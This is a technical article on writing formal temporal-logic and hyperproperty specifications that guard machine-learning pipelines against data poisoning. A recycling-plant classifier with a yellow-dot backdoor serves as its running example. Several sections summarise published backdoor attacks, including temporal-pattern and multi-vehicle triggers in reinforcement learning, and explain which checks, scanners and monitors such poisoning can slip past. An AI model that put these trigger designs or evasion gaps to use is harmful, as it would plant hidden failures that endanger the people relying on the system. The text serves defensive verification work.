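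The formula G (B ⊆ L), "at every step, every record in the current batch is on the list", is equivalent to the W version as long as nobody takes records off the list. If the reviewer withdraws approval of some photographs after a complaint, the G version forbids any further use of them, but the W version still allows it because they were once on the list. A plant that expects to withdraw approvals therefore needs the G version.

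The list should contain fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's content, and not web addresses. Otherwise the buyer of an expired domain could swap a photograph after the reviewer had approved it. The budgets for each source fit into the same scheme:

G (for every source j: D contains at most k_j records from j)

A program can check both formulas with lookups if it can trust the recorded source. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one way to establish that trust. Services called oracles fetch the data and prove that it came from approved sources, and a trusted computing environment then certifies which sources and training code produced the model.

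A run that satisfies the approval property has used only records that a reviewer accepted. Those records can still include correctly labelled poisoned records, in which the reviewer sees nothing wrong, and anything that a dishonest reviewer approves.

### A floor under clean accuracy

An engineer who wants clean accuracy never to fall below a floor during training might start with this formula, where → means "if … then":

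G (phase = train → acc(θ, V) ≥ c)

With c = 90%, practically every honest run violates it. A four-class model with random parameters is right about a quarter of the time, as at s₂. The engineer really means that accuracy must not drop below the floor once it has got there:

G ((phase = train and acc(θ, V) ≥ c) → (acc(θ, V) ≥ c) W (phase ≠ train))

State s₂ no longer causes a violation, but the fall in accuracy from 93% to 88% at s₄ does. A drop like this can have an innocent cause, such as too large a step size, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack. A model that never reaches 90% satisfies the formula, so the engineer can add G (phase = deploy → acc(θ, V) ≥ c) to require an accuracy of at least c at deployment.

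Anyone with the parameters and V can recompute the accuracy exactly. But recomputing it after every update takes a lot of computation, and an engineer who measures only at every 500th update misses any dip between measurements. V should come from the plant's own cameras, because an attacker who can mislabel photographs in V can distort the measurement.

The property is useful against poisoning that aims to make the model fail in general, but it gives no protection against the yellow-dot backdoor, because the model at s₅ has that backdoor and still scores 98%.

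### Correct answers on triggered inputs

Let A_τ be an attack dataset of 1,000 battery photographs to which someone has added the trigger τ. The strictest property is that the deployed model gets all of them right, for every trigger in the family T:

G (phase = deploy → for every τ in T and every x in A_τ: f_θ(x) = "battery")

Suppose that T contains only the yellow dot, in one size and position, and that the model at s₅ labels 970 of the 1,000 photographs "paper". At most 30 answers are correct, so the formula is false. A single wrong answer would also make it false. A clean model that is right on 98% of batteries makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000, so this yes-or-no form rejects nearly every clean model along with the poisoned one.

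A threshold on the attack success rate (ASR) separates them:

G (phase = deploy → for every τ in T: ASR(θ, A_τ) ≤ 5%)

This version permits up to 50 batteries labelled "paper", so 970 is far over the limit. But the plant accepts some failures without knowing what they have in common. If one brand makes up 4% of the attack dataset, a backdoor that works only on that brand produces 40 failures and can pass. The threshold also counts only the label "paper", so a model that called every dotted battery "metal" would have an attack success rate of zero despite mislabelling all of them. Where every wrong answer matters, the engineer should limit the error rate instead.

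A violation does not prove that the trigger caused the errors, as the backdoor experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* showed. To isolate the trigger's effect, the engineer can add a limit on the difference:

G (phase = deploy → for every τ in T: ASR(θ, A_τ) − ASR(θ, A₀) ≤ 2 percentage points)

Here A₀ contains the same 1,000 photographs without the trigger. If the model classifies 10 of them as "paper", the dot raises that rate by 96 percentage points. Both measurements use the same model in the same state, so this is still a property of one run. It does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. To show that, the engineer would have to compare the run with an unpoisoned one.

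The words "for every τ" should stay outside the success rate, so that the limit applies to each τ separately. A dot of 3 × 3 pixels has 900 possible positions on a 32 × 32 photograph. A backdoor that responds to only one position would add about 0.1 percentage points to the average success rate, so a limit on the average would miss it. Testing one colour in all positions takes 900,000 classifications, which is practical. If T includes every possible colouring of the patch, there are too many cases to run, and the engineer needs a verifier that can check the whole family at once.

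The operator G adds little while the parameters θ at the belt stay the same. It matters when the plant updates its model, because each new θ must be checked again.

### Datasets as possible worlds

The trigger property is mostly a statement about a dataset. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) presents a modal logic for such statements. In a modal logic, a formula can be true in one "possible world" and false in another. In Kawamoto's logic, each possible world is a dataset, and the modal operators transform or test it.

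Each record in a world consists of an input x, its correct label and the label that the classifier predicts. ψ_ℓ(x) means "the classifier labels x as ℓ", and h_ℓ(x) means "the correct label of x is ℓ". The main operators are below, in slightly adapted notation, where ψ stands for a statement about one record and p for a statement about a dataset.

| Formula | True of dataset w when |
|---|---|
| P_I ψ | the share of records in w that satisfy ψ lies in the interval I |
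| ψ ⊃ p | w has records that satisfy ψ, and p is true of the dataset they form |
| Δ_τ p | p is true of τ(w), the dataset that the transformation τ makes from w |
| K p | p is true of every dataset within a distance ε of w |

Accuracy for a class ℓ then becomes P_I (ψ_ℓ(x) ↔ h_ℓ(x)), where ↔ means "exactly when". With I = [0.9, 1], this is a floor of 90%. Kawamoto's formula for robustness against a targeted attack is

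K (h_ℓ(x) ⊃ P_[1−δ, 1] not ψ_target(x))

The property holds for a test dataset if, in every dataset close to it, the classifier gives the attacker's label to at most a fraction δ of the inputs whose correct label is ℓ. Two datasets are close if you can pair their inputs so that the two inputs in each pair differ by at most ε.

Kawamoto had adversarial examples in mind, such as a panda with faint noise that a classifier takes for a gibbon. A yellow dot changes a few pixels a lot, so a distance suited to faint noise leaves it out. The engineer can choose a distance that counts changed pixels, or replace K with the transformation that adds the dot:

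Δ_τ (h_battery(x) ⊃ P_[0.95, 1] not ψ_paper(x))

This combination of Kawamoto's operators was written for the plant. The model gives 3% of the 1,000 photographs a label other than "paper", so the formula is false. The ⊃ formula is also safer than the "for every x in A_τ" version if a loading error leaves the attack dataset empty. The "for every x" version is then true and the check passes, while the ⊃ formula is false because there are no batteries to test.

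A program can check a formula without K in one pass through a finite dataset. Formulas with K refer to other datasets, possibly infinitely many, and Kawamoto acknowledges that nobody can enumerate all the inputs an adversary might choose. The logic defines the requirement exactly but includes no method for proving that it holds.

Kawamoto's work does not cover poisoning. It sets aside temporal properties, the quality of training data and the properties of learning algorithms, and takes the classifier as given. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019), an earlier version, has the same exclusions. A formula can refer to the training dataset, and Kawamoto uses this to detect overfitting by comparing the classifier's error on training data with its error on test data. But the classifier stays fixed while the datasets vary, so no formula can express how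 altered training records would have changed it. To put a dataset formula inside G, as the trigger property does, an engineer has to add the trace and evaluate the formula with the parameters of each state.

### An alarm after poisoning

An alarm should follow any poisoning. The obvious formula is

G (poisoned → F alarm)

Let "poisoned" mean that D contains a record from the attacker, which is true from s₀ onwards in the plant's run. There has been no alarm by s₅, but this does not make the formula false, because an alarm at s₆ would satisfy it. No finite log can show that the formula is false, so an auditor who finds no alarm for years after a poisoning still cannot report a violation.

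The repair is to forbid deployment until there has been an alarm:

G (poisoned → (phase ≠ deploy) W alarm)

The run violates this at s₅, when the model goes live without an alarm, and no later event can undo the violation. If U replaced W, the formula would again require an eventual alarm.

The repaired formula has a gap of its own, since it places no restriction on what happens after the alarm. Someone could switch off the siren and install the model a minute later. A companion formula prevents this:

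G ((alarm and phase ≠ deploy) → (phase ≠ deploy) W cleared)

Here "cleared" becomes true when a named person signs off the investigation.

The engineer could also repair the property by adding a deadline. If states carry timestamps, the property can be written as G (poisoned → F_[0, 10 days] alarm), which a run violates as soon as ten days pass after a poisoned state without an alarm. The deadline makes explicit the detection time assumed in the budget of 400 photographs, and the plant can test that assumption with a drill in which its own staff play the attacker.

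### What anyone can observe

A monitor cannot use any formula that contains "poisoned", because nobody at the plant can tell whether a photograph is poisoned. If they could, they would delete the poisoned photographs. Before relying on a formula, an engineer should ask who can evaluate each statement in it, what evidence they would use, and whether the attacker could change the answer.

| Statement | Can anyone observe it? |
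|---|---|
| r is on the approved list | Yes, by comparing fingerprints |
| Accuracy on V is at least c | Yes, exactly for V; for new photographs it is an estimate |
| The attack success rate is at most 5% for a short list of triggers | Yes, by running the model |
| The same for a very large family of triggers | Only through a proof |
| The model's answer for the object now on the belt is correct | Not in time, since a person would have to identify the object |
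| There has been an alarm | Yes, if the attacker cannot edit the log |
| The dataset is poisoned | Usually not, unless the attacker's records come to light |

The usual solution is to replace "poisoned" with the result of a scan. A monitor can enforce G (flagged → (phase ≠ deploy) W cleared), but this formula doesn't cover poisoned data that the scanner misses. Suppose that 100 of the 400 photographs are poisoned and the scanner recognises 80% of them. If the engineer removes the flagged photographs and signs off, 20 poisoned ones remain in the training data, yet the run satisfies the formula. Inferring "not poisoned" from "not flagged" requires an assumption about the scanner, which needs separate evidence.

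A log should also distinguish a clean scan from a missing one. If it records only "poison found: yes or no", both can appear as "no". *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses four values for evidence about the security of AI development, which keeps "unknown" and "inconsistent" separate from true and false. Drechsler and Plump prove six invariants that force a system to admit only confirmed evidence. Applied to the plant, this rule would keep the gate closed if the scan never ran or if two scanners disagreed. They also explored their small reference implementation exhaustively up to a bound. They found that one component could get another to misuse its authority in a tool call, and closed this gap by requiring a record of where each request came from.

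*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) shows what remains when an engineer keeps only checkable statements. Its claims for releasing a model cover the identity and fingerprint of the files, their format, any embedded code, scan results with tool versions, a summary of evaluations, and the permissions the model needs. A gate can check all of these before deployment, but none establishes that the model has no backdoor.

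An engineer can check a system's design for weaknesses that would let poison in, rather than look for the poison itself. *Towards logical specification of adversarial examples in machine learning*, by Marwa Zeroual, Brahim Hamid, Morayo Adedjouma and Jason Jaskolka, takes this approach to adversarial examples. They model the software as connected components and state the property in first-order and modal logic, without reference to any particular technology. They intend the check for the design stage, before development proceeds, and demonstrated it on a classifier in a recommendation system. They do not appear to have published an equivalent for poisoning or backdoors. For the plant, one could require that no component can write to the training data without a fingerprint check. A violation would reveal an open route, whether or not anyone had used it.

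Security researchers already describe attackers in temporal logic. Yao (2024), in *Formal Trust and Threat Modeling Using Large Language Models*, wrote formulas for operating systems, hypervisors and protected hardware enclaves. A typical one is true if an attacker who exploits a given bug never gains higher privileges. None concerns training data, but the pattern carries over:

G (the attacker controls source j → D contains at most k_j records from j)

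Nobody can observe whether the left side is true, but the plant can guarantee the whole formula by enforcing the right side at all times, as the budget formula above requires. This works whenever the unobservable statement appears only as the condition and the plant controls the consequence.

Other formal work uses logic differently or doesn't use temporal logic. *Formal Logic-guided Robust Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Nguyen, An and colleagues, 2024) uses logic to guide a defence of federated learning, in which separate clients train a shared model on their own data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) treats data poisoning as a breach of integrity in a cryptographic security game, which defines security by what an attacker with stated powers can achieve. The game's definition includes the attacker's moves, so "poisoned" is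 a legitimate term there. The term helps with proofs about a design, but a monitor at the plant still cannot evaluate it.

### Triggers that are themselves formulas

In the trigger property, a trigger is a change to a single photograph. But when a system acts step by step, an attacker can spread the trigger over several inputs that each look normal. Researchers have built such backdoors in reinforcement learning, where an agent uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

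*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers from sequential ones. It defines a backdoored policy as one that acts almost like a clean policy on ordinary inputs and almost like a policy the attacker has chosen on triggered inputs. A defender usually has neither policy to compare against, so the definition describes the attack well but is hard to use as a check.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the trigger as a "temporal logic formula". They attacked an agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines, assuming that its owner had outsourced the training. Each basic constraint in the formula combines two readings from the stream of jobs, for instance by subtracting one from the other, and compares the result with a constant. The attacker joins these constraints with "and", "or" and "if … then … else".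 For example, a trigger could be a rise in load followed by a fall of a certain size.

The syntax has no "always" or "eventually", so the formulas are temporal only in that they relate readings from different moments. Whether a formula holds depends on a short window, at most ten steps in the experiments, so a monitor that had the formula could evaluate it with a small buffer. The backdoored scheduler reached an average clean accuracy of 97.8% and an attack success rate of 97.5%. During training, the attacker reversed the rewards for a set number of steps after each trigger, and so also chose how long the misbehaviour lasted.

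This duration has to appear in the specification. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, compare earlier attacks and find effects that last for one step, effects that persist, and effects whose length the attacker controls. In their own attack on simulated self-driving cars, a nearby driver activates the backdoor by manoeuvring in a certain way. It succeeded more than 98.5% of the time and changed performance by at most 3.1%. If a property covers only the action at the moment of the trigger, a car that swerves two seconds later satisfies it. A property composed for this purpose is

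G (trig → G_[0, m] safe)

"trig" is true in the state that completes the trigger, "safe" describes the current action, and G_[0, m] means "now and for the next m steps". For an effect that persists, plain G replaces G_[0, m].

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) justifies treating "trig" as a statement about one state. It divides all states into normal and triggered ones, encodes the trigger's progress in the state, and treats an image patch as a sequence of length one. As with "poisoned", only the attacker knows where "trig" holds, so the defender has to use a family of guesses instead.

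Some of these triggers involve position as well as time. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a trigger that combines two parts: a logical formula about the positions of units in a game, and a set of actions by a unit the attacker controls.

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) poisoned the recorded drives from which simulated driving agents learn, so that the movements of other cars became the trigger. They described these movements in signal temporal logic, which applies to measured quantities such as position and gives each temporal operator a time window.

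| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | F_[a, b] (car in region R) | The car is in R at some time between a and b |
| Avoid | G_[a, b] not (car in region R) | The car stays out of R from a to b |
| Stay | G_[a, b] (car in region R) | The car remains in R from a to b |

To describe two cars that pass the victim at the same time, Chen and colleagues join one Reach formula per car with "and". This combined formula also holds when the cars pass at different times within their windows. If both windows last four seconds, one car can pass at the beginning and the other at the end. The stricter formula F_[a, b] (car 1 in R₁ and car 2 in R₂) requires both cars to be in their regions at the same moment. A defender who uses such formulas to define a trigger family should choose between them deliberately, since the looser one covers many more situations.

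Signal temporal logic also provides a score, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and grows as the trajectory fits it more closely. Chen and colleagues used this score to select suitable trajectories from a simulator. With 10% of the training data poisoned, an agent on the easy map completed all 100 test drives without the trigger and failed all 100 when the trigger, two cars passing it together, was present. With a more complex trigger, in which one car brakes suddenly while another overtakes, the agent failed 90% of drives on the easy map and 56% on the hard one. The poisoned agent also failed 21% of drives on the hard map without a trigger, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 56%.

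Smoothing the recorded trajectories during training cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted action was sudden braking, but the rate stayed at 100% when the action was a left turn. A second defence during training, clipping unusually large gradients and adding noise, did not lower the rate for either action.

At first, the backdoor also responded to patterns that did not satisfy the attacker's formula. An agent with the two-car trigger would react when only one car passed, and on the hard map such near misses made it fail every drive. Chen and colleagues then added similar but untriggered trajectories with normal driving to the training data, and the failure rate for near misses fell to 11%. If an attacker skips this step, a defender can expose the backdoor with a trigger family that includes a pattern close to the real trigger but not the trigger itself. Otherwise,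 the family may have to include the real trigger.

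## Writing a property that compares two training runs

Suppose the plant's new model labels a battery "paper", and the engineer suspects the 400 photographs from the public source. The training log lists every photograph and every update, but it cannot show how the model would have labelled the battery without those 400. The claim that the poison changed the prediction therefore involves two runs, the actual one and another on different data.

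A formula checked against one run at a time cannot express "poison makes no difference", even if each state records more. Suppose two pipelines ignore their training data: one always learns to answer "battery" and the other always learns to answer "paper". Poison makes no difference to either, so the formula must accept every run of both. A third pipeline might learn "battery" from the clean data and "paper" from the poisoned data. Its clean run has the same data, parameters and outputs as a run of the first pipeline, and its poisoned run matches a run of the second. The formula therefore accepts both runs, although the poison changes the answer.

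Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty (*Hyperproperties*, 2009). An ordinary trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of the system's traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets.

A finite stretch of one trace is enough to prove that a system violates a safety property. For some hyperproperties, called 2-safety hyperproperties, the proof takes finite stretches of two traces. Robustness to poisoning is one of these. If two training runs use nearly the same data but produce models that give different answers for the same photograph, the logs of the two runs prove a violation, and no later run can undo it.

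Clarkson and Schneider proved that any 2-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a doubled system, in which two copies run side by side and each state is a pair, one from each copy. An engineer can therefore write the requirement in an existing temporal logic. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA*, a talk on this approach, recommends TLA+, a specification language already used in industry that comes with a program for checking formulas.

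### The two-run formula

Naming the two traces in the formula is usually more convenient. HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), adds quantifiers over traces to the operators G, F, U and W. ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "for some trace π". A subscript shows which trace a statement is about, so ŷ_π is the model's output on trace π. The quantifiers come first, and the temporal operators then advance along all the named traces in step. For example, G (ŷ_π = ŷ_π′) is true if the two traces have the same output in state 0, in state 1, and so on.

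For the plant, let each trace begin when the dataset D is complete. Let r stand for everything else that goes into training: the code, the settings, any downloaded weights and the random seed. Let d(D, D′) be the number of changes that turn one dataset into the other. Robustness to poisoning is then:

∀π. ∀π′. (d(D_π, D_π′) ≤ k and r_π = r_π′) → G ((both in phase deploy and x_π = x_π′) → ŷ_π = ŷ_π′)

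Suppose two training runs are set up identically, except that their datasets may differ by up to k records. The property requires the two resulting models to give the same answer whenever both are at the belt and receive the same photograph.

The formula resembles noninterference, a security property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Noninterference requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. A related property, observational determinism, has a particularly simple HyperLTL formula, where l is the public input and o the public output:

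∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

A property that protects secrets can require two runs with the same public input to produce the same public output, whatever their secret inputs were. The same property can be adapted to poisoning by substituting the attacker's records for the secret input and the deployed model's answers for the public output. It then requires that the attacker's records have no influence on the model's answers.

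Strict noninterference makes no sense for training data, since a model that no record can influence has learned nothing. The condition d ≤ k limits the requirement to small changes. Security researchers make similar exceptions for programs that have to reveal some information, such as whether a password is correct. For a password checker, Clarkson and colleagues add a condition to the formula so that it compares two runs only if the password was correct in both or wrong in both.

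### A learner small enough to check by hand

Suppose a learner receives 11 labelled e-mails, 7 "ham" (wanted mail) and 4 "spam". It ignores their content, and its model gives every new e-mail the majority label, here "ham".

| Attacker's change | Ham : spam | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 : 4 | ham |
| Relabel 1 ham as spam | 6 : 5 | ham |
| Relabel 2 ham as spam | 5 : 6 | spam |
| Insert 3 spam | 7 : 7 | depends on how the learner breaks ties |
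| Insert 4 spam | 7 : 8 | spam |
| Delete 3 ham | 4 : 4 | depends on how the learner breaks ties |
| Delete 4 ham | 3 : 4 | spam |

Ham leads by 3. An insertion or deletion can reduce the lead by 1, and a changed label can reduce it by 2. With k = 2, the prediction is robust if the budget allows only insertions, but not if it allows label changes. Whether the prediction is "robust to two poisoned records" therefore depends on which changes the specification allows the attacker to make to a record.

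At k = 3, the result for insertions depends on how the learner breaks the tie. The prediction is robust if the learner always resolves ties as "ham", but if it breaks them at random, some seeds give "spam" and the property is false. Ties also occur in decision-tree learning, when two splits of the data score equally well. The verifier in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* tracks every choice the learner could make when this happens.

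Of the 55 ways to change two of the 11 labels, only the 21 that change two ham labels reverse the answer. A tester who tried one pair at random would miss the problem 62% of the time.

The example also shows a flaw in the two-run formula as written. The formula compares every pair of datasets, including one with 6 ham and 5 spam and another with 5 ham and 6 spam, so it is false for this learner even when k = 1. The same is true of any useful learner, because if a dataset from which it learns "ham" is changed one record at a time into a dataset from which it learns "spam", a single record must reverse the answer at some step.

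The solution is to fix one of the two datasets. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* does this in its definition. For a learner L, a particular training set T and a particular input x, robustness means:

for every T′ in Δ(T): L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x)

Δ(T) is the set of datasets that the specification allows as alternatives to T. In the HyperLTL formula, the engineer can add the condition D_π = D₀, where D₀ is the plant's actual dataset. The definition also fixes the input x, because the label of a photograph that the model can barely classify may change after one altered record, even if the model is otherwise stable. The engineer has to list the inputs for which the answer must not change.

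### Counting the differences between datasets

Each basic symbol in HyperLTL is true or false in one state of one trace. An equality such as ŷ_π = ŷ_π′ is shorthand for a combination of these symbols: "ŷ_π is paper exactly when ŷ_π′ is paper", and likewise for every other class. The condition d(D_π, D_π′) ≤ k is harder to express because it requires counting.

One way to count appears in Finkbeiner (2025), *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey that includes a formula for comparing transmitted code words. With X p for "p holds in the next state", it reads:

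Ham(−1, π, π′) = false

Ham(k, π, π′) = (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ((o_π ↔ not o_π′) and X Ham(k − 1, π, π′))

The outputs agree until the first difference, which uses one unit of the budget k. The count then continues from the next state with k − 1. If the pipeline loads one record per state, the same recursion can compare records instead of outputs. Finkbeiner's text describes Ham(d) as a distance of "less than d", but Ham(0) is true of two identical sequences, so the recursion means "at most d". The distinction matters for a budget because the e-mail learner withstands one changed label but not two.

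This method compares records by position, so one photograph inserted at the front shifts all the others and can make every position differ. The plant can avoid this by reserving k empty slots in the dataset for the attacker's insertions, so that each insertion counts as one difference.

Alternatively, the engineer can include the attacker in the model of the pipeline. Both runs start from the same dataset, and a counter in the state goes up by one whenever the attacker changes a record. "The counter is at most k" is then an ordinary statement about one trace. Finkbeiner also lists extensions of HyperLTL that handle data directly, including HyperTSL, which has functions and predicates for describing software with infinitely many states.

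### Runs of different lengths

Suppose the plant trains for ten passes with batches of 100. Its 20,000 photographs take 2,000 updates, but if an attacker inserts 200 more photographs, training takes 2,020 updates. The poisoned model is then deployed on the belt 20 states later. If both models receive the same sequence of photographs after deployment, the poisoned model also receives each one 20 states later. HyperLTL compares only states with the same number. If all the photographs are different, x_π = x_π′ is never true while both models are deployed, so the formula is true without comparing any of the models' answers.

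Finite logs have a similar problem. Finkbeiner notes that evaluation in the finite-trace version of HyperLTL stops at the end of the shortest trace. If the clean run's log ends after ten classifications, the poisoned model has not yet reached the belt at that point, so there is again nothing to compare.

Differences in timing can also make a formula false when nothing is wrong. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a small program that satisfies the original definition of observational determinism but violates the HyperLTL version, only because one branch updates its output a step later than the other.

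The empty slots fix this problem too, if the training program treats each one as a record with zero gradient. Both runs then have 20,200 slots and make 2,020 updates. If the plant cannot change its training program, it can end every run by having the model classify a fixed list of test photographs and storing the answers in the final state. Clarkson and Schneider turn a finished run into an infinite trace by repeating its final state forever. Both traces therefore reach their final states eventually, and ordinary HyperLTL can compare them:

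G ((finished_π and finished_π′) → answers_π = answers_π′)

This does not work for a model that the plant keeps updating, because its run has no final state. Asynchronous variants of HyperLTL are designed for such cases. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) adds "trajectories", which determine at each step which traces advance and which wait. Beutner and Finkbeiner use an equivalent version that quantifies over copies of a trace in which some states repeat. A formula can then require that, for every pair of runs, states can be repeated so that the runs' answers line up.

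This flexibility makes the formulas much harder to check. For a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether any HyperLTL formula holds, but no algorithm can do this for every asynchronous formula. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) shows that the problem is as hard as deciding the truth of arbitrary statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Beutner and Finkbeiner instead use a game in which a refuter builds the runs step by step and a verifier lines them up. A winning strategy for the verifier proves the formula, but the verifier may have no winning strategy even when the formula holds.

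Real training runs have too many states to check directly, even for plain HyperLTL. Clarkson and colleagues showed that formulas whose quantifiers are all ∀, like the robustness formula, are among the easiest to check, in time polynomial in the number of states. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible parameter settings, so practical proof methods have to reason about large sets of runs at once.

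### Randomness in training

Training is random, so two runs on identical data can produce models that classify a borderline photograph differently. The condition r_π = r_π′ requires both runs to use the same seed, so that these differences don't make the formula false.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) uses the same technique to test finished models. One of its properties is that a program landing a simulated spacecraft should succeed at least as often when the ground is lower, because it has more time to land. The simulation is random, so the property compares ten runs on each terrain, 20 in total, using the same seeds for both.

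Using the same seed for both training runs is not always enough to make them comparable, because the seed can shuffle 20,000 and 20,200 photographs into unrelated orders. The runs could then differ because of the batch order instead of the content of the poison. With the empty slots, both runs shuffle 20,200 slots, and each clean photograph lands in the same batch in both. Some randomness may remain because parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

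Weakening the second quantifier to ∃ allows for randomness but makes the property far too weak. It then requires only that, for every run on the clean data, there is a run on the poisoned data, with some seed, that gives the same answer. Suppose that poisoning raises the share of seeds for which the model calls a certain battery "paper" from 1% to 97%. Both answers are still possible on both datasets, so the weakened formula is true. The formula may also become false when the plant restricts itself to a single seed. Clarkson and Schneider point out that removing some of a system's possible runs can break a property of this kind, but never a safety hyperproperty.

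A better approach is to compare probabilities. Let P_D be the probability, over random seeds, that training on D produces a model that answers "battery" for the photograph in question. The requirement is then:

for every D′ within the budget: |P_D₀ − P_D′| ≤ ε

Requirements like this are called probabilistic hyperproperties. One example is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. A natural model for poisoning is a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes some of the choices and the rest are random. Here, the attacker chooses the poison and the seed is random. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, note that checking such processes against properties written in two established logics, HyperPCTL and PHL, is undecidable. They therefore study a smaller class of properties that compare the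 probabilities of different events, possibly across independent runs. On benchmarks within this class, their program was orders of magnitude faster than more general ones.

The logic in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) can also express limits on sums and differences of probabilities across runs. Statistical methods estimate these probabilities from sampled runs, which takes a lot of computation when each run is a full training job. Suppose the plant trains 100 models on D₀, of which 98 classify the battery correctly, and 100 on one poisoned dataset, of which 95 do. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so it could easily be due to chance. More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but only for that poisoned dataset.

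### When a robust prediction is still wrong

The formula compares the plant's dataset D₀ with others, but D₀ may already contain poison. Suppose an attacker inserted 4 of the 7 ham e-mails in D₀. The clean data had 3 ham and 4 spam, so the correct answer was "spam", but the full set of 11 e-mails gives "ham". If ties go to "ham", this prediction is robust to three insertions, which means only that three more spam e-mails would not change the wrong answer the attacker caused.

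To find out whether earlier poison could have changed the prediction, the engineer has to work backwards from the training set T. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* defines Δ(T) as the set of datasets that an attacker could have turned into T. If the attacker might have inserted up to k records, Δ(T) contains every dataset left after deleting up to k records from T. For the e-mails, the backward check still passes with k = 3, because three deletions at most produce a tie. It fails with k = 4, when Δ(T) includes the true clean dataset. A passed check therefore means that the prediction matches the one from clean data only if k is at least the number of poisoned records in T.

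Both models can misclassify x for reasons unrelated to the attacker. For example, a learner that labels every email "ham" is robust under any budget. The engineer should therefore also require that the model trained on D₀ classifies x correctly. Together with robustness, this implies that every model trained on a dataset within the attacker's budget does too.

Because of the condition r_π = r_π′, the formula can also miss a backdoor that both runs share. If the plant downloads weights with a yellow-dot backdoor, both runs start from those weights. Both models may then label a dotted battery "paper", and the formula is still true. The same applies to a backdoor in the architecture. The formula covers only attacks through the training records, so the weights and code need separate checks.

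### Predictions, accuracy and parameters

The requirement "poisoning must not change the model" can refer to the model's answer for one input, its accuracy on a test set, or its parameters. Let θ be the parameters learned from D₀ and θ′ those learned from any dataset within the budget.

| What must be robust | Requirement |
|---|---|
| One prediction | f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) |
| Accuracy on a test set V | acc(θ, V) − acc(θ′, V) ≤ δ |
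| Parameters | ‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ ρ |

*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) separates yes-or-no properties from quantitative ones, and both kinds can compare several runs. The requirement on a prediction is yes-or-no, but for the other two someone has to choose a tolerance.

If every prediction on V is robust, accuracy on V cannot change, but accuracy can stay the same even when individual predictions change. Suppose that the clean model gets 1,960 of 2,000 test photographs right, including all four of one brand of battery. A poisoned model could get those four wrong and correctly classify four others that the clean model got wrong. Its accuracy would still be 98%, so the accuracy requirement would hold even with δ = 0, although the targeted attack had succeeded.

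Some accuracy requirements are trace properties and others are hyperproperties. "Each run within the budget reaches at least 95%" is a trace property because it can be checked one run at a time. "The average over all runs is at least 95%" is a hyperproperty, but no finite set of runs below 95% can refute it, since enough runs above 95% could still raise the average. Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction for a computer service's mean response time.

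Single predictions can be much more fragile than overall accuracy. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) considers an input x that a learner already gets wrong with some fixed probability. It proves that corrupting at most a constant times √m of the m training examples can make the learner get x wrong almost every time. For the plant's 20,000 photographs, √m is about 141, although the constant could make the actual number much larger or smaller. The engineer should therefore expect proofs of robustness to fail for inputs that the model already often gets wrong.

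Parameters are the most sensitive of the three, since almost any changed record shifts them slightly. A limit on the shift is useful only with a margin. Suppose the e-mail learner stores the share of ham as its single parameter and outputs "ham" if the share is above 0.5. The parameter is 7/11, or about 0.636, so the margin is 0.136. Changing one label shifts the parameter by 0.091, which is within the margin, but changing two shifts it by 0.182, which reverses the output.

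Large parameter changes can also be harmless. If two units in a neural network swap places along with all their connections, many parameters change but every prediction stays the same. Exceeding a limit on parameter change is therefore weak evidence that any prediction has changed. A proven limit can still be valuable because it covers all inputs at once. Sosnin and colleagues base their certificate on such a limit.

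## Enforcing the properties while the pipeline runs

Many of the single-run properties concern events that the plant can record, such as which data a reviewer approved, which data the program trained on and which model went to the belt, so a monitor can check them as the events arrive. The log of one run is not enough to check a property that compares two training runs.

### From a formula to a monitor

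A training run ends, so its log is a finite trace, and the temporal operators need a small adjustment: F p ("eventually p") is false if the trace ends before p has happened. "The scan is eventually complete" is therefore false for a run that ends before the scan is complete. For an open-ended run, no log could show that the property is false, because the scan might still be completed later.

While the run continues, the monitor has seen only the first part of the trace. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts that are standard in this field:

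| Verdict | If the run ended now, the formula would be | Could later events change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Currently satisfied | true | Yes |
| Permanently satisfied | true | No |
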